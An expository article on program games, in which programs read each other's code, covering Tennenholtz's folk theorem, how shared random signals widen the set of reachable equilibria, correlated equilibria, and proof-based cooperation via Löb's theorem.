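# Shared randomness and cooperation among programs that can read each other's code

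## Games played by programs that read each other's code

Game theory studies situations in which what one party gets depends on what the others do. In an ordinary game, the players choose their own actions. In a program game, each player instead submits a computer program, which receives the source code of all the other programs and then chooses an action for the player. The player who submits a program is called its principal. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that such games could model AI agents, smart contracts and institutions that are transparent to one another. Letting the programs read each other's code makes some outcomes stable that otherwise would not be, and letting them see the same random numbers can make even more outcomes stable.

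### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences. Two players each either cooperate or defect. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these payoffs, with Row's number first:

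| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one unit whatever Column does, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

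Whether a game is a prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order of its payoffs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the order as T > R > P > S, where T (for "temptation") is what a player gets by defecting on a cooperator, R ("reward") is what each gets if both cooperate, P ("punishment") is what each gets if both defect, and S ("sucker") is what a lone cooperator gets. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives a version in dollars in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a conversation with Filan. Each player can take $1 or give the other player $3. Two players who care only about their own money get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each.

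### The terms the theory needs

The prisoner's dilemma is a normal-form game, which consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The player then cares about the average payoff. If Row cooperates with probability 1/2 and Column always cooperates, Row gets 2 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of 2.5.

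A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium in Howard's table, since a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, even if the players may randomize between moves. Mutual cooperation, for example, is not an equilibrium because either player could rise from 2 to 3 by defecting.

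A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player if the player responds as well as possible. In symbols, for player *i*,

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for the mixed strategies of everyone else, $a_i$ for an action of player *i*, and $u_i$ for player *i*'s average payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is 1. Column can hold Row to 1 by defecting but cannot push Row any lower, because Row can always defect too.

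Players can make a threat harsher by mixing, which means choosing among their actions at random. Suppose two players each show a side of a coin, and Row wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. Row can win every time if Column always shows heads, but averages 0 whatever Row does if Column shows each side half the time, so Row's minimax payoff is 0. When several players punish one, the minimax payoff is defined with each of them randomising independently.

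A list of payoffs is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff, and strictly so if it gives every player more. In the prisoner's dilemma, a payoff of 2 for each player is strictly individually rational. The pair 0 and 3 is not individually rational, since the first player could get 1 by defecting.

### Cooperation by comparing code

Now let the players submit programs. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, illustrates the setting with two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each does better if both allow it than if neither does, and each would like best to refuse while the other allows it. A program that simply outputs "cooperate" or "defect" changes nothing about this. But a program is also a file, and another program can read a file. Tennenholtz traces this double role to John von Neumann's 1945 draft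 on computer design. It permits the following program:

```
if the other program's text = my text
    then cooperate
    else defect
```

If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects and the deviating player gets at most 1. The matching programs therefore form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium, a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by replacing only their own. This is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the moves are programs.

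The dominance argument still holds for actions, but the players now choose programs. The argument compares Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed, and here Column's action depends on the program that Row submits. Against the code-comparing program, "always defect" earns 1 and a copy of the code-comparing program earns 2, so "always defect" no longer dominates.

Both players submitting programs that always defect is still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues show that any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomize survives in the program game, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and plays that player's equilibrium action. The program game therefore adds mutual cooperation as an equilibrium but keeps mutual defection, and the equilibrium concept alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

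Howard gives some reason to expect the better outcome. He imagines a tournament in which every program plays every other program once. The entrants are five copies of "always defect" and five of the code-comparing program, which he calls MIRROR. A defector gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR program gets 2 from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

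A program that compares its own text with another program's cannot store a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solves this by writing the program in two parts, where the second part is a quotation of the first. The first part checks that the other program begins with the quoted text and then continues with that same text in quotation marks, so only an identical program passes. Howard prints a working version in BASIC that runs to 37 lines. Tennenholtz instead builds a term for "my program" into the programming language, and Cooper and colleagues likewise assume that every program has access to its own code.

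Two programs need not be identical to cooperate by recognising each other. Howard gives two examples in reply to the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, and so are not playing a prisoner's dilemma. In the first, each program compares only the subroutine that handles this game, so the two can differ in everything else they do. In the second, program P recognises Q and Q recognises P, but neither recognises itself, so each cooperates with the other and not with a copy of itself.

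This also distinguishes the result from Anatol Rapoport's older argument that two fully rational players in the same position must reason alike and so might as well both cooperate. His argument depends on a view of what rationality is and of whether one person's choice can determine another's. The program game needs no such view, because each program takes the other's text as input and their outputs determine the payoffs.

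Several people arrived at the idea separately. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered just before his own article went to print. Ariel Rubinstein discussed it in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and in 2004 Tennenholtz gave it its present name and proved a general theorem about it.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The theorem says which payoffs players can reach in this way in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. It needs two preparations.

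If both players submit programs that run the other player's program to find out what it will do, each run starts another and neither program ever chooses an action. Tennenholtz avoids this by allowing only programs without loops, built from assignments, comparisons and if-then-else statements, which always halt. He notes that a richer language would require a rule that every program must reach an action whatever the other programs are. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* instead allows general programs and lowers a player's payoff as computation time increases.

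The second concerns which payoffs are possible. Payoffs are feasible without correlation if the players can reach them on average by mixed strategies, each randomising independently, and feasible with correlation if the players can reach them when their random choices may be linked. Some payoffs are feasible only with correlation. Suppose two players each choose left or right. If both go left, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go right, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. Otherwise they get nothing. With one coin that both can see, they can go left on heads and right on tails, and average 1.5 each. If each tosses their own coin, they choose different sides half the time and average 0.75 each, which is the highest equal average they can reach with independent mixed strategies.

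Tennenholtz's theorem applies to any normal-form game played only by programs that are certain to halt, in the sense above. A list of payoffs is the result of some program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and feasible without correlation, which means the programs randomise independently. This restriction is easy to overlook because Tennenholtz writes only "feasible" in the theorem. But his definition makes it clear, and he adds in a footnote that the result involves no "convex hull" of programs, that is, no averaging over different outcomes by a common draw. Cooper and colleagues include the words "without correlation" when they state the theorem.

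Theorems of this type are called folk theorems, after a family of results about repeated games. In a repeated game, players can sustain almost any reasonable outcome because they can punish a defection in later rounds. A program game is played only once, but a program can detect a deviation in another player's code before anyone acts and punish it in that same play.

To illustrate the proof, suppose that in Howard's prisoner's dilemma the players want Row to always cooperate and Column to cooperate with probability 3/4. Row then averages 1.5 and Column 2.25, both above the minimax payoff of 1. Both players submit the same program, which defects if the other player's text differs from its own. If the texts match, it always cooperates when playing for Row and cooperates with probability 3/4 when playing for Column. If Column wants to cooperate with probability 0.74 instead, it has to change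 the text, so Row's program defects and Column's average payoff is at most 1.

When there are more than two players, the common text also lists, for each player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to the minimax payoff. If one player's text differs from the rest, the other programs play the strategies listed against that player. The deviator then gets at most the minimax payoff. By individual rationality, this is no more than the player would have got by submitting the common text.

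Tennenholtz's written proof stops there, but the converse has a short proof. Each program outputs its own probabilities and the draws are independent, so all equilibrium payoffs are feasible without correlation. The programs in his language can test only whether texts are equal, so they respond in the same way to every text that none of the other players has submitted. A player can write a new text that does as well as possible against that fixed response, and this yields at least the minimax payoff, so no player gets less than that in equilibrium.

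These programs output a mixed strategy as a probability, and the computer then draws the action. Comparing the programs' texts therefore detects a change in the probability even if the drawn action is the same. Programs that learn about each other in other ways do not automatically detect such changes. For example, *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes programs that run the opponent's code, and others have proposed programs that try to prove what that code will do.

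### Random numbers as an input

To study programs that run other programs, Cooper and colleagues move the randomness from the output to the input. Their programs are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same action. The input includes endless sequences of numbers, each drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. A program that should cooperate with probability 3/4 takes a number from its sequence and cooperates if that number is below 0.75.

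There are two kinds of sequence. The shared sequence $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ is identical for all programs. A private sequence $x^i_0, x^i_1, x^i_2, \ldots$ goes to player *i*'s program alone and is independent of everyone else's. In the correlated program game every program receives the code of the other programs, the shared sequence and a private sequence of its own. Player *i*'s action is then

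$$a_i = p_i(p_{-i}, r, x^i),$$

where $p_i$ is the player's program and $p_{-i}$ the programs of the others. In the uncorrelated program game there is no shared sequence, and each program receives only a private one. Tennenholtz's theorem, in the form that Cooper and colleagues give it, is a theorem about the uncorrelated game.

In the left-or-right game, both players can submit the program "go left if the first random number is below 1/2, otherwise go right". If the programs read that number from the shared sequence, they always match, and the players average 1.5 each. In the uncorrelated game, the players average 0.75 each with the same programs, because each program reads its own random number.

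Because the random numbers are part of a program's input, whoever runs the program, including another program that simulates it, can choose them. If each program instead tossed its own coins while running, a program that simulated another would get new tosses each time and could not choose them.

When Row's program simulates Column's, it can pass on the shared random sequence unchanged. If Column's program uses no other random numbers, the simulated action is the same one Column's program will take, even though its actions look random over many plays. Row's program can also pass on an altered sequence, for example one with the first few numbers removed. Cooper and colleagues rely on such alterations to keep simulations from running forever. Their version of the epsilon-grounded bot, a program that stops simulating with a small probability at each level, reads its stopping point from the sequence,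 so the program that calls it can make it stop sooner.

Private random numbers are different because Row's program has no copy of Column's sequence and must substitute other numbers when it simulates Column's program. If Column's program cooperates whenever its first private number is below 0.9, a simulation with substitute numbers shows cooperation 90% of the time, and the real run independently ends in defection 10% of the time. In 9% of plays, therefore, the simulation shows cooperation but Column's program defects. Row's program could estimate the 0.9 well by repeating the simulation with many different numbers, but it still couldn't tell what Column's program will do in the current play.

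## Deciding whether a common random signal is needed

Giving every program the same random numbers takes some trouble, because someone has to generate them and the principals have to trust whoever does. Many agreements don't need shared random numbers. In Howard's prisoner's dilemma, two identical code-comparing programs always cooperate without using any randomness. With somewhat different payoffs, however, both players would prefer some agreements that their programs can't carry out without a common signal.

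### A game where one defector is better than none

Suppose Row and Column get these payoffs, with Row's number first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 10 |
| **Row defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma. Row gains 7 by defecting if Column cooperates and 1 by defecting if Column defects, so defecting dominates, and each player's minimax payoff is 1. But the gain from defecting alone is now so large that the players' combined payoff is higher when one defects (10) than when both cooperate (6). Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) use a similar game, fight-or-relinquish, in *A commitment folk theorem*. If both players fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything.

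If both players can see the same coin flip, they can agree that only Row defects on heads and only Column defects on tails. Each then averages 5. No agreement can give both players more than 5, since their payoffs never total more than 10.

In any single play, one player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If the payoffs were money, a cautious player might prefer a guaranteed 3. But in game theory, payoffs measure how much each player values an outcome, so a player always prefers the higher average.

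Now take the coin away and let each player randomise alone. If Row cooperates with probability $p$ and Column with probability $q$, Row's average payoff is

$$3pq + 10(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 9q - 6pq,$$

and Column's is $1 - q + 9p - 6pq$. The difference between them is $10(q-p)$, so the players get equal payoffs only if they cooperate with equal probability. Each then gets

$$1 + 8p - 6p^2,$$

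which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 11/3, or about 3.67. Both players cooperate in 4/9 of plays, exactly one defects in another 4/9, and both defect in the remaining 1/9. With the coin, exactly one defects every time. Players who randomise independently with equal probabilities can never achieve that in more than half of all plays.

Unequal probabilities don't help the player who is worse off. Row's payoff falls as $p$ rises, so if Row cooperates at least as often as Column, Row gets at most $1 + 8q - 6q^2$, which is again at most 11/3. Therefore, at least one player gets no more than 11/3, however the two mix.

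### The coin and the code each fall short alone

Suppose the players have the coin but choose their own actions. On heads, Column is supposed to cooperate while Row defects. Column gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. On tails, Row is in the same position. Both players therefore defect whatever the coin shows, and get 1 each. A more elaborate signal would not change this, since defecting gives a player a higher payoff whichever action the other player takes.

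Suppose instead that the players submit programs that read each other's code but have only private random numbers. By Tennenholtz's theorem, they can then reach 11/3 each but not 5 each, which is feasible only with correlation. The programs do have their two texts in common, and they could compute a number from these texts to pick the defector. But the texts are the same in every play, so the same player would be the defector every time. (Principals who choose among several programs at random can get around this, which is one way of making a coin of their own.)

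With both the coin and the code, each player can submit this program:

```
if the other program's text = my text
    then if the first shared number is below 1/2
        then defect if playing for Row, cooperate if playing for Column
        else cooperate if playing for Row, defect if playing for Column
    else defect
```

A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, compared with 5 for the common program. The highest equal payoffs that the players can reach in equilibrium, when each submits a single program or chooses a single strategy, are therefore:

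| | Private randomness only | Common coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose their own actions** | 1 | 1 |
| **Programs read each other's code** | 11/3 | 5 |

Kalai and colleagues find a similar gap in a version of their game where a player who fights must also choose between two styles of fighting. Players using Tennenholtz's programs get at most 3⅛ each, but they would get 5 each if their choices were linked.

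The principals also have to submit their programs before anyone knows the shared number. While the number is unknown, the common program is worth 5 to each side. If Column's principal already knew that the number was below 1/2, the common program would be worth 0 to Column, and a program that always defects would be worth 1.

### All the payoffs that a common signal adds

The same reasoning applies to targets other than 5 each. Write each cell of the payoff table as a point, so that the game above gives (3, 3), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (1, 1). With a common signal, the players can average these points using any weights they like:

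$$v = \sum_a \lambda_a\, u(a), \qquad \lambda_a \ge 0, \qquad \sum_a \lambda_a = 1.$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible outcomes, $u(a)$ is the list of payoffs in outcome $a$, and $\lambda_a$ is the probability of that outcome. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the payoff table. With two players, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points.

A single shared number between 0 and 1 is enough to reach any point in the convex hull. The players divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per outcome, each as long as the probability they want for that outcome. They then play the outcome whose piece contains the number. If Row alone defects when the number is below 0.7 and Column alone defects otherwise, Row averages 7 and Column averages 3. Kalai and colleagues use the same encoding to prove their general theorem.

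For the game above, the convex hull is a triangle with corners at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1). Mutual cooperation, at (3, 3), is inside it, halfway between (1, 1) and (5, 5), the midpoint of the opposite side. Individual rationality requires that each player get at least 1, which leaves a smaller triangle with corners at (1, 1), (9, 1) and (1, 9). Programs that see a common signal have an equilibrium at every point in this smaller triangle that gives both players more than 1. Cooper and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of players, and for programs that simulate one another instead of comparing texts.

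Independent mixing gives a smaller, non-convex set of payoffs. The players can reach (10, 0) and (0, 10) without any randomness, but they can't reach the midpoint, (5, 5), or the point (7, 3). For (7, 3), the gap of 4 between the payoffs requires $q = p + 0.4$. Row's payoff is then $4.6 + 5.6p - 6p^2$, which never exceeds about 5.9, and at that maximum Column gets about 1.9. A designer can use this kind of calculation to check whether independent probabilities can produce a target or whether it needs a signal.

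### Signals that players follow without any commitment

Game theorists studied common signals long before program games. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a signal although nothing binds them to it. One way to picture it is with a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and then privately tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. In symbols, for every action $a_i$ that the mediator sometimes recommends to player *i*, and every alternative $a_i'$,

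$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \mid a_i] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \mid a_i].$$

The left-or-right game, in which two players want to choose the same side but disagree about which, has a correlated equilibrium of this kind. If both players know that heads means left, neither wants to go right on heads, because a player who goes right alone gets nothing. The coin flip determines which of two Nash equilibria they play. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes software for computing equilibria and includes a similar example, in which a coin flip lets two players choose fairly between the outcomes they each prefer, and neither has a reason to depart from the result.

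Private recommendations can give players a higher average payoff than a public coin. In the game of Chicken, two drivers each dare or yield. They get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both yield, only the first driver dares, or only the second dares) and privately tells each driver their own move. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding is worth 4 on average and daring 3.5. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, so daring is worth 7 and yielding 6. Both drivers therefore obey, and they average 5 each. A public coin that decides which driver dares would give them an average of 4.5 each. If both drivers could see the mediator's whole draw, they would disobey when it was "both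 yield", because each would gain by daring.

In the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, Aumann's test rules out every agreement except mutual defection, because a player who hears "cooperate" does better by defecting, whatever the mediator has told the other. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about fight-or-relinquish, where the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 2, while players who can commit conditionally can get 5 each. They explain that a player who disobeys a mediator does not affect what the other does, whereas a principal who submits a different program also changes the other program's action.

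If the target passes Aumann's test, the players need a common random signal but don't need programs that read each other's code. They need both if the target fails the test and they cannot reach it by mixing independently.

### A coin that the punished player cannot see

The examples above use randomness to carry out an agreement. When at least two players punish a third, randomness can also make the punishment harsher, but only if the third player cannot see the random signal.

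Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose H or T in order to punish player 3, who chooses A or B. Player 3's payoffs are:

| | Both choose H | Both choose T | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 3 chooses A** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 3 chooses B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To hurt her, the punishers have to match each other without letting her predict which side they will match on. If they choose H independently with probabilities $h_1$ and $h_2$, she gets 0 from A with probability $h_1h_2$ and 0 from B with probability $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)$. She will choose the action with the smaller probability of getting 0. The product of the two probabilities is $h_1(1-h_1) \cdot h_2(1-h_2)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The punishers achieve 1/4 if each tosses a fair coin, so her minimax payoff is 3/4.

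If the punishers share a coin flip that she cannot see, they can both choose H on heads and T on tails. Either of her actions then gives her 0 half the time, so she averages 1/2. The punishers cannot reduce her average further, because the probabilities of two Hs and two Ts add up to at most 1, and she can pick the action that fails less often.

If she also sees the coin, she chooses B on heads and A on tails and gets 1 every time. The punishers would do better to ignore the coin and randomise independently, which again holds her to 3/4. In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) study an equivalent game and give a general argument that a signal is useless to a team if the opponent also sees it. Some value of the signal gives the team its best result against an opponent who knows that value. The team can always play as though that value had come up, and will do at least as well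 as by following the signal.

In the correlated program game, every program receives the shared sequence, including that of a player who has deviated. The sequence therefore makes new agreements possible but does not make any punishment harsher, so Cooper and colleagues define individual rationality by what independent punishers can do. Suppose players 1 and 2 agree always to choose H, and player 3 agrees to choose A with probability 0.4, which gives her an average of 0.6. They need no signal to carry this out. But player 3 can get 3/4 by submitting a different program, unless the punishers share a coin hidden from her program.

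Kalai and colleagues make the opposite assumption when they extend their theorem to more than two players, letting the punishers coordinate against the deviator. A payoff of 0.6 is individually rational by that standard, so two folk theorems that sound the same can allow different agreements.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) show in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* how punishers could obtain a hidden signal in a repeated game. After a player deviates, the others use their next moves to send one another an encrypted random seed. The deviator sees these moves but lacks the computing power to decrypt the seed. The punishers then feed the seed into a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't have the seed, and use those outputs to coordinate from then on. A program game played only once has no earlier rounds for this exchange, so the punishers would have to receive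 the hidden signal along with their other inputs.

Any player might deviate, so one hidden signal is not enough. Three players need three signals, one for each pair, and four players need one for each group of three. Brice and colleagues analyse a game in which three punishers share signals only in pairs. The punishers win if they all name the same side of a coin as their opponent. They win with probability 1/8 if they randomise independently, 1/4 if only one pair shares a signal, and 1/2 if all three share one.

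With a separate signal for each pair, the best the team can do is about 0.278. Each signal is a number between 0 and 1, and each member says heads if both numbers they can see are at least a threshold $\alpha$, and tails otherwise. All three say heads if all three numbers are at least $\alpha$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^3$. All three say tails if at least two of the numbers are below $\alpha$, which has probability $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$. The opponent chooses the less likely side, so the team makes the two probabilities equal. This gives $\alpha^3 - 3\alpha + 1 = 0$, or $\alpha \approx 0.347$.

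*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) gives a limit on how much a hidden signal can add. In games with $n$ players, $m$ actions each, and one player opposed to all the rest, a team that can link its choices gets at most $m^{n-2}$ times as much as one that cannot, and some games reach this limit. With two punishers and two actions, the limit is 2, which is the ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 in the example above. With three punishers, it is 4, the ratio of 1/2 to 1/8.

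Linked punishments are also easier to calculate. Linear programming, a fast, standard method, finds the best linked punishment, whereas Basilico and colleagues cite results showing that the best independent punishment is hard even to approximate. This matters to anyone writing a program that must contain a punishment for every player.

A two-player game has only one punisher, who has nobody to coordinate with. A program in such a game should use the shared numbers for the agreed actions and its private numbers for random punishments. For example, in the coin-matching game, Column punishes Row by picking a side at random. If Column's program used the shared sequence for this, Row's program could read the same number, show the same side and win every time. The punishers in the proof by Cooper and colleagues also randomise independently.

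### When the principals can do without a signal

Before arranging a source of common random numbers, a designer can check whether one of these cases applies.

- The target is a single outcome, such as 3 each from mutual cooperation, and the programs compare code. Programs that simulate one another are a different matter. They can use a common signal to stop their simulations together, and in a game about three pirates Cooper and colleagues show that such programs can fail to reach even a single outcome without one.
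- The target is a mixture that the players can produce independently, and the programs reveal their probabilities in their code. In the game above, this covers 11/3 each. A signal would add 4/3 per play for each player, which may or may not be worth the trouble of arranging it.
- The payoffs are additively separable, which means that each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. Averages then depend only on how often each player takes each action, so linking the choices changes nothing, for agreements or for punishments. With two players, the test is whether a change of action is worth the same to a player whatever the other does. In Howard's prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gains 1, so it passes. In the game above, defecting gains either 7 or 1, so it fails.
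- The players will meet many times and are patient. They can then take turns at being the defector and average about 5 each without a coin. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), an earlier version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, recalls the general result that patient players in a repeated game can reach every individually rational point of the convex hull.
- For punishment, one fixed combination of actions already holds a deviator as low as any linked choices could. In both prisoner's dilemmas, defecting does this, so a hidden coin would add nothing.

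## Choosing how the programs examine one another

A program that receives another program's code can compare the code with a known text, try to prove what the other program will do, or run it. All three methods make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. They differ in which cooperative programs they recognise, how long they take, and how much a shared signal helps them.

### Comparing text

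The program that picks a defector by a shared coin also works in other games, with any number of players. The common text then lists which part of the interval from 0 to 1 belongs to each agreed outcome, and the punishment for each player.

```
if every other program's text = my text
    then find the outcome whose piece contains the first shared number
         and play my part in it
else if exactly one other program's text differs from mine
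    then play my part in the punishment listed for that player,
         using my private numbers
else play the first action on my list
```

This program can reach any individually rational payoffs that are feasible with correlation. The shared number produces the agreed mixture of outcomes, and a player who submits a different text gets at most the minimax payoff, as in Tennenholtz's proof. The programs compare texts before they read any shared number, so they detect deviators without using it.

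The weakness of this method is that harmless differences also lead to defection. Suppose one principal writes "if the first shared number is below 1/2" and the other writes "if 1/2 is above the first shared number". Their programs would otherwise do the same thing in every play, but the texts differ, so both defect and each player gets 1 instead of 5. Oesterheld gives Filan the examples of an extra space and of a program that tests whether the texts are different instead of whether they are equal. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds that a comment in the code is enough to cause defection, and that a program in C++ will defect against its counterpart in Python.

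In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the code-comparing program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. They consider giving it a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody would still have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. A looser test, such as looking for a certain word, is easy to abuse. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

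### Proving that the other program cooperates

What matters to a player is what the other program does, not how its author wrote it. Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program they call FairBot:

```
if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with me
    then cooperate
    else defect
```

The proof must start from fixed axioms. Barasz and colleagues use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as whole numbers, so these axioms also allow proofs about programs and about what is provable.

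If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its opponent in Howard's prisoner's dilemma can therefore get at most 2, by cooperating. It is hard to see what two FairBots will do when they meet, because each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were asked this question, about 95% predicted that the search for a proof would fail and both would defect.

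In fact, both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if the axioms prove } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then they prove } P.$$

The axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that they can already prove. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If the axioms proved that the hypothesis is true if provable, they would also prove the hypothesis itself, and they would then have proved a false statement if the hypothesis were false.

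Now take two FairBots that different people have written. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

1. The code of the first program shows that □B → A, and the code of the second shows that □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. The axioms therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
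4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The argument relies mainly on Löb's theorem, whose own proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which Critch and colleagues describe in words. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. Step 3 gives □C → C, so C follows by Löb's theorem.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ is provable, then C". Logic has a standard method for constructing such sentences.
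2. Suppose Ψ is provable. The axioms can then also prove that Ψ is provable, since they can verify the proof. Putting these two facts together gives a proof of C. So □Ψ → □C.
3. Since □C → C, it follows that □Ψ → C.
4. This is exactly what Ψ says, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ is provable, step 3 gives C.

A single finite proof settles both programs' decisions, so neither program has to trace the other's reasoning about its reasoning, and there is no infinite regress.

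The result depends on what the programs try to prove, not on whether cooperation is better for them. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions swapped, even though it sounds friendlier than FairBot.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described is not yet a real program, because no algorithm can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch therefore has it search only through proofs of at most $k$ characters. Write $\Box_k P$ for "P has a proof of at most $k$ characters". His version of Löb's theorem, which he published in a journal in 2019, concerns a statement $p(k)$ that depends on the limit. Suppose the axioms prove that

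$$\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k) \quad \text{for all } k,$$

where $f$ is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is some threshold above which the axioms prove $p(k)$ for every $k$.

How fast $f(k)$ must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when it has to be verified from the axioms. Critch expects the increase to be proportional in practical proof systems, in which case $f(k)$ only has to outgrow the logarithm of $k$. This is enough because the argument with Ψ needs to be written only once for all large $k$, and applying it to a particular $k$ only requires inserting that number, which takes about $\log k$ characters. The proofs that the argument needs therefore grow like $\log k$ and eventually fit within the limit.

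For two FairBots with the same limit $k$, $p(k)$ is the statement that they cooperate, and $f(k)$ is $k$. They defect if $k$ is too small for any useful proof and cooperate once it is large enough. The limits can differ, and the programs don't have to be FairBots. Critch shows that two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, both limits are large enough, and the searches allow longer proofs for longer opponents.

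The programs need only some common ground in logic. According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots can cooperate even if their axioms contradict each other, as long as both sets of axioms can prove everything that some weaker set proves, and the weaker set supports the argument above.

### Adding a coin to the proof

In the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, a proof-based program can also use the shared coin that picks the defector:

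```
if there is a proof that the other program keeps the agreement with me,
   both on heads and on tails
    then do my part for the side that came up
    else defect
```

Now let A be the statement that Row's program keeps the agreement on both sides of the coin, and let B be the same statement about Column's program. The five steps still hold, so both programs keep the agreement. A deviating program gets 5 if it provably keeps the agreement too. Otherwise its opponent defects, and it gets at most 1.

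The proof has to cover both outcomes of the coin flip. If Row's program checked only the outcome that occurred, Column could submit a program that always defects. When Column is supposed to defect, Row's program finds that Column is keeping the agreement and cooperates, so Column gets 10. When Column is supposed to cooperate, Row defects and Column gets 1 instead of 0, for an average of 5.5 across the two outcomes. Comparing the programs' texts avoids this problem automatically, because the text contains what the program does in both cases.

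A shared random number also helps programs that cooperate only some of the time. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least $q$. If two copies of this program use independent random numbers, they both cooperate with probability $q^2$. If they read the same number, they cooperate in the same plays, so the probability that both cooperate is $q$. For $q = 0.9$, this raises mutual cooperation from 81% of plays to 90%.

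With unlimited proof search, the argument for the coin should extend to other two-player games, with the minimax punishment in place of defection. Games with three or more players are harder. If player 3 deviates, programs 1 and 2 both leave the agreement to punish her. Program 1 then finds no proof that program 2 keeps the agreement and no proof that program 3 does, so it can't tell from this which player to punish.

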